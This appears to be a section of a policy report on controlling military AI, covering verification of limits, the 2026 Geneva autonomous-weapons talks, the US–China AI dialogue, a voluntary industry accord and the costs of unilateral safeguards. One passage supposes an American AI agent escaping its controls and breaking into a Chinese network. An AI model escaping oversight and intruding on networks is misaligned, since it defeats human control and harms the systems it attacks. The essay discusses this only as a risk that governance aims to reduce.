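A drone that a pilot steers may look exactly like one that picks its own targets, and a technician can turn one into the other by loading new software after an inspection. Inspecting the software creates a security risk, because an inspector who understands how a drone recognises tanks also knows how to hide a tank from it. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty's definitions can be out of date before governments finish negotiating.

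Some limits would be easier to check than others:

| Limit | What outsiders could check | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of large drones | Count them | Hide some |
| Size of AI data centres | Power use, cooling and chips | Spread the work over smaller sites |
| A person approves each strike | Records, after the event | Falsify the records, or approve without looking |
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Procedures and launch equipment | Change the software later |
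| Drones keep their distance from the rival's ships | What the ships' crews see | Hard to do unnoticed |

Limits on data centres would do little to slow military adoption, since a small model can run inside a drone. Limits on visible behaviour are more promising. For example, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union against dangerous manoeuvres by their warships and aircraft at sea needed no inspectors, because each crew could see what the other was doing.

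Past efforts to limit weapons have a mixed record. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building a programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Before 1991, Iraq hid much of its nuclear weapons work from inspectors who visited regularly. Yet in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts, without a treaty or inspections. Both men also had a selfish motive, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and its weapons might have ended up in the wrong hands.

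*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* (Fujimoto and Benz) suggests that the time for formal limits on AI may not have come. It proposes confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed cuts. For example, states could tell each other how they test military AI. Scharre adds that funding tests may convince a rival more than a statement does, because tests cost money.

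### Talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It has had some success, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes campaigners' hopes for the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had drawn up "elements for an instrument" that could form the basis of a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted binding rules by the end of the year. In October, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), 163 states backed a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument.

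Early on 21 November, the conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The group of experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft at about two in the morning still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had gone, reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports the same outcome. It also quotes activists who accuse the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

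Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, without the states that object. Governments did this with landmines, which more than 160 countries have banned under a 1997 treaty. The treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left because they feared neighbouring Russia, which had kept its mines.

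A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced only non-binding statements, and fewer governments supported the latest one:

| Summit | Countries that endorsed its statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

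At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some countries reluctant to sign.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according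 to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A direct line of communication between rival governments is most useful against risks they share. If an American AI agent escaped its controls and broke into a Chinese network, a prompt call might persuade Chinese officials that the intrusion was not an attack. A call would not protect a state whose own network had become easier to break into. The line also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

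Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope unclear, because he referred at one point to any military decision and at another only to major military actions. On the narrower reading, a president who orders a war has met the condition, even if software then picks every target. Hardly any government would want to start a war without a human decision, so the narrower promise concedes very little.

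China's account of the meeting said there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi promised to cooperate in the same week that the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent insisted that American companies had to keep their lead. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. So far the dialogue has produced a way to talk during an accident, but no limit that either side could check.

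### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

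The accord covers how companies govern themselves, but not how armed forces use what they buy. It could still help a military customer, since an auditor who found weak security at a supplier would also help protect the supplier's classified work. But a company could pass every audit and sell the Pentagon a model that an officer then connects to far too many systems.

Congress can bind the Pentagon, though it has mostly asked for information. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. It also required yearly reports on autonomous weapons until 2029. The act for 2026 required the department to write a policy on the security of its AI. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because they are in statute, but a duty to write a policy does not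 determine how strict the policy will be.

The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review them before development and again before use. But the rule is an internal directive, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The European Union's AI Act, often described as the world's strictest AI law, exempts systems that are solely for military use.

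Oversight also needs staff. Auditors found that the Pentagon had left most posts in its responsible AI division empty, and a new law or accord would not fill them by itself.

### Whether restraint rewards cheats

The usual objection to restraint is that a careful state gives a careless one an advantage. The US National Security Commission on AI expected Russia and China to field AI systems with less testing than the United States would. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a race to superintelligence, a state that is behind may keep racing because the leader has paused. States can also break bans they have signed, as the Soviet Union did for years with its biological weapons programme.

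It is less clear how much the Soviet Union gained from the cheating. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

The objection is strong against some safeguards and weak against others. Suppose that two states have both adopted an AI system and each expects to lose 2 from breaches. A safeguard would halve that loss but also make the system slower, which costs a state some of its position if its rival does not do the same:

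| | Neither state uses the safeguard | Only this state uses it | Both use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard that costs 0.5 in position** | −2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| **Safeguard that costs 1.5 in position** | −2 | −2.5 | −1 |

The less burdensome safeguard is worth having even if the rival cheats, but the more demanding one is worth having only if the rival uses it too. It therefore needs an agreement that lets each side check that the other is complying.

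Changing default passwords and refusing an ordering agent access to records it doesn't need clearly belong in the first row. Scharre would put rigorous testing there too, because a force whose AI does what its commanders intend is stronger in the long run. Abiri goes further, arguing that good regulation often speeds companies up by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental rules for civilian industry, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Waiting for a person to approve every shot at a drone swarm probably belongs in the second row, because a state that did so alone could lose the battle.
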